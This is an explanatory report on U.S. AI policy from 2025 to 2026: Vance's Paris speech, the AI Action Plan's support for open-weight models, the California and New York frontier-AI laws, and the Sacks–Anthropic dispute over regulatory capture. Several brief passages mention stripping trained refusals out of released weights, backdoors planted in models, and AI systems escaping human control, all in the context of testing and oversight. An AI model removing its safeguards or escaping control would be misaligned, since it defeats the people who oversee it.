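# The Trump administration on open-weight AI and on AI companies that ask for safety rules

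## What did JD Vance say in Paris about incumbents and safety rules?

Officials in the second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, want American developers to publish AI models that anyone can download. They also suspect that large AI companies ask for safety regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Vice President JD Vance made the best-known statement of that suspicion on 11 February 2025, in a speech to the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and technology companies.

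### Open-weight and closed models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training. O'Brien (2024), in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, says they influence how the model performs. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer's help or permission.

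The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers that it or its partners control. Customers send text and get text back, and the developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" is an older and stricter term from software, where it means the freedom to use, study, change and share a program. Many developers of open-weight models keep their training data and code private, so outsiders can alter the models but not rebuild them. Politicians and journalists mostly call open-weight models "open source" too.

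A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without handing data to a supplier. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a stake because it invests in AI start-ups, points out that researchers also rely on open source to reproduce and verify one another's results. But once people have copies of a model, its developer cannot delete them, see how they are used or make anyone install a fix. Refusals trained into the model offer limited protection, because a user with the weights can train them out.

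Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to serve the public instead serve the companies they regulate, for example by burdening their rivals. This usually happens through the cost of lawyers and auditors, which a company with billions in revenue can easily afford but a start-up may not survive. Capture does not require bad faith, since an executive can sincerely fear a danger and still profit from the rule against it. Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to worry, because a law that made developers responsible for what users do with a model, or required them to be able to switch it off, would be far easier to obey with a closed model. This concern connects the administration's position on open-weight AI with its position on AI companies that ask for safety rules.

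### The policy Trump inherited

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required any company using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train a model to tell the federal government about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Every model public at the time was estimated to have used less computing than that. The order did not require companies to get a licence to train or release a model.

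Biden also told the Commerce Department to study open models. In July 2024, O'Brien reported, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify restricting models with widely available weights, though it wanted officials to keep monitoring the dangers and be ready to act if they grew. Alan Davidson, the agency's head, contrasted this with the "strong narrative about risk" of a year earlier. So on open weights, as distinct from AI safety in general, Trump inherited a policy that already leaned towards release.

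Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. On 23 January 2025 he signed a replacement that called for a plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. The White House published that plan in July as the AI Action Plan.

### Vance, Sacks and the investors

Vance worked in venture capital before entering politics. *Who Has JD Vance’s Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024), a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that he worked for the investor Peter Thiel, then founded his own fund with money from backers including Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In 2021 Thiel introduced him to David Sacks, an investor and former PayPal executive, who later donated to Vance and raised money for him.

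In December 2024 Trump named Sacks his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post generally known as "AI czar". Sacks held it until March 2026. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he had reached the 130-day limit on his kind of government employment, and that he moved to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. The council's members include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

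These ties matter because investors were making the complaint about incumbents before it became government policy. *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs' Populist* (Wright, 2024) described a split in Silicon Valley. The leaders of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI said that AI needed regulation, while venture capitalists like Andreessen answered that these companies wanted rules to lock in their lead. Vance sided with the venture capitalists. Third Way observed that they have an interest too, since they make their money by investing in newcomers. That does not make them wrong about the incumbents, but anyone who discounts one group's arguments because of self-interest should do the same for the other group.

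### The speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes, and the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) covers the whole speech. He had not come to talk about AI safety, he said, but about "AI opportunity". He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
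- AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship.
- The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it created jobs.

Vance mentioned incumbents twice. The first time, about a minute into the speech and before his four points, he said that restricting AI's development now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. He gave no argument for this.

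Vance returned to the subject about eight minutes later. He said a new industrial revolution was within reach, but it would not come if overregulation scared off innovators, or if "massive players" came to dominate AI and used it to censor people or control their thoughts. He said those demanding the most aggressive regulation were "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, political leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the people or the incumbent.

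Vance made a claim about who asks for safety rules and raised a question about who benefits from them. Anyone could check the claim against lobbying records and public statements, but he named no company or proposal, and "very often" is imprecise. Knowing who asked for a rule doesn't settle who benefits, because an incumbent may ask for a rule that serves the public, itself, or both. Answering that question requires reading the rule to see who must comply, what compliance would cost, and whether small developers are exempt.

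Biden's reporting duty is a fair test of whether safety rules protect incumbents. Its threshold exempted nearly every start-up and covered only companies that could afford the very largest training runs, so it is hard to see how it shielded incumbents from competition. A critic could reply that any newcomer hoping to compete at the frontier would eventually reach the threshold, and that reporting duties tend to grow. That is a reasonable concern about later rules, but it is weak evidence against this one.

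Later accounts often present Vance's question as a statement. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at the AI company Anthropic, says Vance suggested that companies that ask for regulation might simply be trying to crush future competitors. That is a fair reading of his tone, since he plainly expected his listeners to answer the question one way. But he recommended scrutiny, which a supporter of safety rules could fully accept.

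Vance's one concrete example of a law that hurts small companies was the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, not an AI safety rule. He said that smaller firms face "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of huge fines under it, and that some block European users. The example supports his general point about cost, but it may not apply to rules aimed at a handful of the largest AI developers. He also promised that the administration would not "snuff out" start-ups and graduate students, and that American law would give "little tech" a level playing field with the giants. He did not explain how the law would do that. The phrase "little tech" comes from the investor Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who had published a manifesto called "The Little Tech Agenda" the previous July.

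Vance was dismissive of safety concerns halfway through the speech, when he said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He was more careful near the end. He told a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, a weapon he described as dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones, and added that he was not throwing "all concerns about safety" out. He said, though, that focus matters, and that the focus should be on opportunity.

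In Paris, Vance did not mention open-source or open-weight models. He used the word "open" to describe America's regulatory environment and the marketplace of ideas, and he spoke of "openness and collaboration" with allies. He also said the administration would guard American AI against theft and misuse and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". That promise is in tension with releasing open-weight models, because adversaries can download published weights too.

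### What he had said about open models in 2024

The link between incumbents and open models comes from Vance's time as a senator for Ohio, and his admirers have overstated it. On 11 July 2024, days before Trump picked him as running mate, he spoke at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-732*, shows that he began with a danger he took seriously, chatbots that help predators reach children. He then worried that such legitimate concerns would justify premature regulation that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". He said that chief executives of large technology companies kept coming to Congress to describe the terrible dangers of AI and demand fast action, and that a law passed under that pressure would favour them over the consumer.

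The witness he put this to, a Mr. Reed who spoke for an association of small app developers, agreed and explained how it would happen, which the Paris speech does not. When other senators asked about proposals to license large language models, Reed predicted that the licences would go to trillion-dollar companies with the time and the lawyers to get them, leaving "three, four, maybe five competitors". His written testimony, though, disputed that a handful of firms dominated the market and opposed limits on what large cloud companies may build. Another witness, the law professor Ryan Calo, drew a different conclusion from the cost of compliance. He told the committee that the law should have tiers, since Google, Meta and Amazon can comply with much stricter rules than a small business can. Calo was talking about privacy, but his answer also fits safety rules. If the objection to them is cost,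 lawmakers can put that cost on the companies able to bear it.

Vance did not mention open models in his spoken remarks at the hearing either, but enthusiasts still heard an endorsement. VentureBeat (2024) collected their posts, including one that credited him with the line "The solution is open source", and could not find that line in the transcript.

Outside the Paris speech, Vance did support open models, mainly as a remedy for political bias. Wright reports that Vance called them "the answer" to the left-wing slant he saw in big technology companies' products, a complaint that had gained force when Google's Gemini model drew America's founding fathers as black. If anyone can customise a model, no single company's values reach everybody. His complaint about regulation targets the same companies and points to the same remedy, more developers with their own models. That July, O'Brien wrote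 that Vance had voiced strong support for open-source AI while warning that big-company CEOs wanted rules to entrench themselves. In Paris, Vance made both complaints, going straight from the incumbents to an image generator that had depicted a black George Washington, but he did not offer open models as a remedy.

Wright also raised an objection that Vance had not answered. Vance wanted America to beat China through light regulation, but the open models he favoured were helping China catch up. In March 2024, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said that most Chinese models were built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

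### The replies

More than sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, which called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy". The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. According to Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, a British government spokesman complained that the text was too vague on global governance and did too little about national security.

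Supporters at home liked the speech mainly for its attack on European regulation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street, praised it as a case for "permissionless innovation" and as the end of a one-month course correction that began with the repeal of Biden's order. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025), then acting head of technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation, focused more on Vance's warning that incumbents use regulation to keep out competitors. The newsletter From the New World went much further than Vance, alleging "collusion" by top AI companies in spreading stories of doom.

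Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a written statement that addressed the event as a whole and did not answer Vance. He wanted the next summit to focus on the risks of AI, the economic upheaval ahead and the need for democracies to keep the lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI was also in Paris, and when reporters pressed him on regulation, he dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe. This was a single remark about Europe only, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that incumbents like OpenAI are pushing for rules.

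Gregory Allen, who runs AI work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, partly agreed with the administration. He told NPR that there was some reason to worry about overregulation, but that abandoning safety and security altogether could give China a chance to lead on both (Shivaram, 2025).

The most direct answer to the passage on incumbents came from Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. In *Emergency blog post*, he shared Vance's worry about regulatory capture and was glad that Vance had not dismissed safety entirely. But he pointed out that the warnings did not come only from big technology companies. An international scientific report, which he considered well protected from industry influence, had also reached worrying conclusions. He added that company leaders had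 little to gain from talking about catastrophic risks under this administration, "yet they continue to talk about them".

His point about the scientific report is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on anyone's motives. His argument about incentives works for Washington, where expressing alarm no longer pleased the government. It is weaker for Brussels and the American state capitals, where legislators were still writing rules that a large company might hope to shape.

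## What does the July 2025 AI Action Plan promise open-weight models?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, five months after Vance's speech in Paris. Its section on open models, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", takes up roughly one of about two dozen pages. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, Trump's national security adviser, signed the plan's introduction, which quotes Vance's line that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The section on open models doesn't mention incumbents or China.

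### Why the White House wants open models

The White House argues that open models help start-ups, which can adapt them "without being dependent on a closed model provider". Businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Academics need them because rigorous experiments often require a model's weights and training data.

The point about start-ups comes closest to Vance's complaint. A start-up that builds on a closed model pays whatever its supplier charges, and the supplier may withdraw the model or launch a competing product. With an open-weight model, the start-up can keep the version it has, but it still depends on someone else for the next one, since few start-ups can afford to train a large model from scratch.

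The point about research applies less well to open-weight models whose training data is private. The plan groups open-source and open-weight models together throughout, so it is unclear whether the government wants the fuller openness that researchers need.

The plan's last reason is that open models could become global standards in parts of business and academic research, which gives them "geostrategic value". The plan doesn't explain how, but computer operating systems are a familiar example. Engineers write software around one product, switching becomes expensive, and the supplier's country gains influence. In July 2025 China was better placed to benefit. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, described Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek as the bedrock of academic research and industry adoption in many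 countries. The White House was partly trying to catch up when it said America needed "leading open models founded on American values".

In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about catastrophic risks from AI, objected to the plan's part about values. He pointed out that a released model keeps its values only as long as its users want it to. Most users probably change little, so the developer's defaults have some influence, but a foreign government that wants a different slant can train one in.

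Under the plan, the choice between open and closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government should "create a supportive environment for open models". As policy, this rules out forcing companies to publish their weights or requiring them to get permission to do so, but the plan isn't law. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI laws and policies, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government and not to private companies.

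Nathan Lambert, who was building open models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), concluded in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that the government can mostly stay out of the way if companies like Google and OpenAI want to release strong open models. If they don't, he argued, someone has to invest in organisations that have no commercial reason to withhold their models.

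### The five recommended actions

The section ends with five recommended actions. Only one, a series of meetings about adoption, mentions open models. The others would help researchers and small companies whatever kind of model they build.

The most ambitious promise is a financial market for computing power. A company that wants a large block of AI chips often has to sign a long contract with a large cloud provider. According to Lambert, a buyer who wants a low price on 1,000 chips usually has to commit for two to three years. The White House would prefer something like a commodity market, where buyers can pay for immediate delivery or fix a price now for delivery later. A university laboratory could then rent 1,000 chips for only the six weeks it needs them. That would remove a real obstacle, but it would help a start-up with a closed model just as much.

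Two actions concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme at the National Science Foundation that gives academics computing time, data and access to commercial models. One is to persuade technology companies to contribute more, and the other is to lay the foundations for a "lean and sustainable" permanent operation. Lambert welcomed both but noted that the NAIRR gives small amounts of computing time to many researchers, while training a strong model takes many chips in one place. The actions could help more academics study open models, but few would be able to build a rival to Qwen.

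OSTP would also publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan to guide federal research spending. This could matter a great deal if it steered grants towards open models. Elsewhere in the Action Plan, the White House says the research plan should give priority to areas including new approaches to AI and work on understanding and controlling models, but it does not say the same about open models.

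Finally, the NTIA would hold meetings to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. In 2024, the agency had found too little evidence for restricting open weights. Lambert called the plan for meetings unexpected but welcome. He argued that American companies release few open models largely because there is little business value in it, and that more customers might change that.

None of the five actions comes with funding, a deadline or a legal duty. Only Congress can appropriate money, but the White House can set deadlines and duties, and it did so in other sections. It called for meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year and sought to "mandate" that federal agencies give suitable staff access to frontier language models. It could also have told agencies to use open models, but FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed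 out that it did not. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had proposed using government purchasing this way in 2023. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies defended the omission, arguing that proprietary software suits many government uses.

### What testing can do once weights are public

Near the end of the plan, the White House warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national-security risks through cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It asks CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The plan doesn't exempt open-weight models, but it doesn't say when the tests should happen or what should follow a bad result. Mowshowitz called the section excellent but asked about both points.

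The timing of tests matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. If a test finds a problem in a closed model, its developer can add a filter the next day. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, notes that released weights cannot be recalled. A test therefore has to come before release to change what the public gets. It also has to measure what the model can do after someone has trained it to stop refusing requests.

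A developer that gets a worrying result before release could retrain the model without the dangerous material, publish a weaker version or keep the weights private. The plan leaves that choice to the developer. It has no instructions for officials if CAISI finds that a model would help someone build a weapon and the company publishes it anyway.

Testing models after release still has some value, mostly for defenders. If CAISI learns that a public model can find a certain kind of software flaw, companies can look for that flaw in their own systems before attackers do. The White House similarly argues that risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Such a preview helps only if America's lead leaves enough time to prepare, and the 2026 release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model close to the frontier, suggested that this time was getting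 shorter.

The plan's biosecurity section would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it calls for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises. Screening does not depend on controlling the model, since it can catch a dangerous order whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or no AI. However, the requirement would not cover buyers without federal funding, and a malicious buyer could well be one of them.

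The plan treats Chinese models separately. CAISI would study whether they repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and publish the results "as appropriate". It would also look for security weaknesses and for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. When a Chinese developer publishes its weights, CAISI can run these tests without the developer's cooperation. It can help a hospital or power company decide whether to install the model, though it cannot undo the release. Lambert, in Interconnects, saw this approach as a sign that Washington was unlikely to ban Qwen or DeepSeek soon.

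### Reactions to the open-weight section

The plan's section on open models surprised people on both sides of the debate. VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* said it elevated a highly technical topic into an urgent national concern.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #60* (2025) that encouraging American companies to release open-weight models with dangerous capabilities would be bad policy, but that the plan's listed actions stopped short of this. They mostly gave resources to academics, who were unlikely to develop frontier models. This could have disappointed anyone hoping for an American open-weight model at the frontier.

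Mowshowitz considered the actions on computing power and the NAIRR "purely good". He had doubts about the NTIA meetings if they meant steering small businesses away from closed models, though he allowed that the government might only want to help small businesses adopt AI. He argued that closed models were usually better and that a business used to open ones might later switch to a Chinese model such as Kimi or DeepSeek. Lambert's observation that start-ups using open models mostly chose Qwen gives this worry some support. But a small clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside company may have no closed model it can use.

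Lambert was the most enthusiastic. He thought the plan clearly supported more investment in open models, "and for the right reasons". He disclosed an interest in the outcome, having co-written Ai2's submission to the government and spoken privately with White House staff. His main concern was fully open models, which have public training data as well as public weights. He warned that without better ones, academics could have plenty of computing power but only outdated models to study.

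The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, mostly described the section without judging it. Its *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* noted the group's earlier support for the NAIRR and pointed to clauses elsewhere in the plan. One calls for data centres to be free of foreign adversaries' technology, including software, which might cause trouble for open-source projects with Chinese contributors.

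Chatham House saw an opportunity for allies such as Britain to build their own products on American open models without upsetting Washington. But it thought the rest of the plan treated allies as customers, above all the proposal to export complete packages of American chips, models and software. A country that runs a downloaded American model on its own machines depends less on the United States than one that buys the whole package. The open-weight section may therefore be worth more to allies than the export programme, even though the White House put far more of the federal government to work on exports.

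### Reactions to the whole plan

Many safety advocates liked more of the plan than they had expected to. The Center for AI Safety praised its proposals on model testing, biosecurity and research into how models work, but objected to its talk of a race for dominance. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* quoted Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who called the plan "cautiously promising". In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, his colleague MacKenzie listed proposals from the group that the White House had taken up, including evaluations for national-security risks.

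Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, also told Transformer that parts of the plan were a step in the right direction. In March, the institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) had called for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and for a compulsory off-switch for all advanced AI. The White House adopted neither proposal, so developers of open-weight models avoided an off-switch rule that they could not have obeyed.

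Anthropic, which sells closed models, said it was encouraged by the plan. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the NAIRR, CAISI's testing, and research on interpretability, but asked for public reporting on safety tests and tighter controls on chip exports to China. The company did not mention open-weight models, though the NAIRR, which it praised, accounts for much of what the plan's open-weight section offers.

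Democrats in Congress objected to the lack of federal rules for developing AI safely and to the plan's pressure on state AI laws, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. Mowshowitz thought many provisions were too weak to achieve their goals and called the plan "insufficient but helpful". Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on risk evaluation but said the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* graded the plan "would be real nice if it happens".

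### What the government had delivered by late 2026

The White House (2025) said the plan contained more than 90 actions that it would take "in the coming weeks and months". Trump signed three executive orders straight away, on exports, permits for data centres, and political bias in the AI that the government buys. None of them put the open-weight section into effect.

Researchers were the first to see progress. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science, about half of it from the foundation. This funding was not among the five actions, but it supported American open models more directly than any of them. The foundation also invited bids to run a permanent NAIRR operations centre, a step towards the lasting operation the plan had recommended. Progress on the other actions is harder to judge, because the White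 House never said what a "healthy" market for computing power would look like or how many businesses the NTIA should reach.

CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in the autumn of 2025. In August 2026, the administration introduced voluntary pre-release tests for some closed models but no open-weight ones.

That same month, OSTP issued the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which updates the official list of critical technologies. CADE reported in *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* that this was the first revision since 2024 and that it cut the categories from 18 to 14. "Artificial intelligence and autonomy" is one of the 14 and has twelve subfields. Stan (2026) reported in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* that open-weight AI is not among them, though digital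 assets and brain-computer interfaces appear elsewhere on the list.

The omission of open weights is weak evidence that the administration had lost interest in them, because the list covers technologies and open weights are a way of releasing one. The list includes large language models in a subfield for foundation models, and the strategy describes the subfields as "not meant to be comprehensive".

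More tellingly, the White House strategy promises to work with partners on standards for critical technologies but does not mention open models, even though standards were the reason those models were said to have "geostrategic value" a year earlier. Nor does it mention the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan that OSTP was supposed to publish. It says OSTP and the National Security Council will coordinate more detailed plans for each listed technology, but it sets no date for them. Stan noted that OSTP had yet to produce the AI plan, which would have to settle where open-weight models stood.

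## Do AI companies that ask for safety rules want to shut out competitors?

Vance asked in Paris whether safety rules would serve incumbents, without naming a company. In October 2025, Sacks named Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, and the two sides were still arguing a year later.

### The accusation in October 2025

The argument began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published on 13 October. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said he was deeply afraid, partly because AI systems were starting to help build their successors. His requests were much milder. He wanted companies to listen to the public, and he wanted the public to force them to share information, such as economic data for people worried about jobs. He did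 not propose licences or any limit on who may build or release a model.

Sacks answered on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Clark found the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, and that AI products should carry something like the labels on food and medicine. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, sided with Sacks and accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in" national laws through California. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic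 "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Hoffman disclosed his venture firm's investment in the company. Sacks replied that Hoffman funded "dirty tricks" against Trump, but did not address his defense of Anthropic.

Amodei gave the fullest reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (21 October 2025). He said Anthropic had backed a California safety law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. He preferred a single federal standard but did not think the country could wait for Congress. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. But Anthropic could welcome start-ups that build on Claude and still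 want fewer that train rival models.

### A "DMV for AI"

In April 2026, a month after leaving his White House post, Sacks said that Anthropic markets its products with fear. In June, Amodei wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", as Quartz (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described Anthropic's proposal, under which qualified outsiders would test models for cyberattack skills, the ability to help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

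The dispute resumed in August on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, when the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". The claim is hearsay, and Baker did not name his sources, but Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself.

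Amodei wrote in a long post on X that people in Silicon Valley offered a "false choice" between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect weak people better than mobs do. In his view, AI concentrates power anyway because the best models need enormous computing resources, and open weights only shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips.

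Sacks replied that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said American models would wait in line for approval while Chinese models would not. In Sacks's summary of the dispute, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*).

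Amodei and Sacks can disagree about this without either being dishonest. Amodei is right that few organisations can train a frontier model, and publishing weights doesn't change that. Sacks is also right that a hospital with its own copy of a model no longer needs the developer's permission to use it.

Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that a regulated market can stay competitive, but restaurants don't need approval for each new dish. Amodei's own comparison with aviation is closer to what he proposes, but it is less reassuring about competition, since two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners. The cost of developing an aircraft explains much of this concentration, as the cost of computing does in AI, but certification probably makes entry harder too.

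### Does Anthropic ask for rules?

Sacks's charge combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that Anthropic asks for rules, that those rules would burden its rivals more than Anthropic, and that its talk of safety is a pretext.

Anthropic does ask for rules. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company gave cautious support to a California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after influencing its revisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse its successor, SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

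But "principally responsible" overstates Anthropic's role. SB 53 had been before California's legislature since January 2025, eight months before Anthropic endorsed it, and New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June. Other incumbents did not join Anthropic in backing SB 53. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August urging him against rules that might drive start-ups out of the state. Brundage, the former OpenAI researcher who had answered Vance in February, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53", in a post quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*.

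### Who carries the burden under SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers rewrote in March 2026 to resemble it, takes effect in January 2027. Under both laws, a "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates.

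A start-up with $20 million in revenue that stays below the computing threshold has no duties as a developer under either law. It would need a lot of investors' money to cross the threshold, but some AI start-ups raise billions before they sell much. The table assumes that the start-up has crossed the threshold, and draws on the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

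| Duty | Start-up with $20 million in revenue | Closed lab above $500 million | Open-weight company above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how it secures unreleased weights | No | Yes | Yes, but the duty doesn't cover weights once released |
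| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Same | Same, but it cannot monitor users who run their own copies |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Protect whistleblowers (California) | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
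| File ownership details and share the regulator's costs (New York) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for breaking the safety rules | None | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million after the first | Same |

Amodei overstated the exemption when he wrote that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below the revenue threshold. A small company that trains a very large model must still publish basic facts, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the state cannot fine it for failing to, and most of the facts (the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses) would fit on a web page. A start-up that only adapts someone else's open-weight model appears to be exempt from the developer duties, because both laws count the computing power that the developer itself used.

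SB 53 requires almost nothing of a ten-person start-up, so it's hard to see how it would keep one out of the market. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objects that a start-up of that size cannot cope with rules designed for a company as large as Anthropic, and calls such rules "barriers to entry". That would be a good objection to a law without exemptions.

The two laws also place nearly the same burden on a large open-weight company as on a closed lab. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, so it triggers the same reports, but neither law requires a developer to be able to withdraw a model or switch it off. The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it or learns enough to believe it happened, so a company that cannot see how people use its model does not break the rule just by being unaware of an incident.

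Anthropic gains something from these laws. Legislators in both states noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so Anthropic has little new to do, while a company of similar size that published less has to catch up. But this is an advantage over other large companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the California law covers five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft. The fines are also small for all of them. Kahn reported Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at an annual pace of $65 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

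### What the exemptions leave unanswered

Legislators can lower a threshold later. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The legislature has declared that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need "additional legislation". The review could also lead to higher thresholds, since it is meant to keep the law aimed at the frontier and at well-resourced developers. If the computing threshold stays the same, more start-ups will exceed it as chips get cheaper.

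New York could expand AI developers' duties without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state financial regulator's rulemaking authority as broad, and the act lets officials consider further reporting and publication requirements. But the $500 million threshold is in the statute, so changing it would require a new law.

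Anthropic's newer proposals are the more serious problem for open-weight developers. In July 2026 Anthropic said it had not called for a blanket ban on open weights, but wanted mandatory safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". If a closed model and an open-weight one are equally good at breaking into computers, the closed lab can pass the test with its filters and customer monitoring in place, but the open-weight model may fail because users can strip out its safeguards.

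So the same rule could keep an open-weight model off the market and let an equally capable closed one through. The safety reason for this, as Amodei has argued, is that nobody can recall released weights. But Anthropic would also have one less competitor. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models, and Sacks's claim about rivals has real support on this point.

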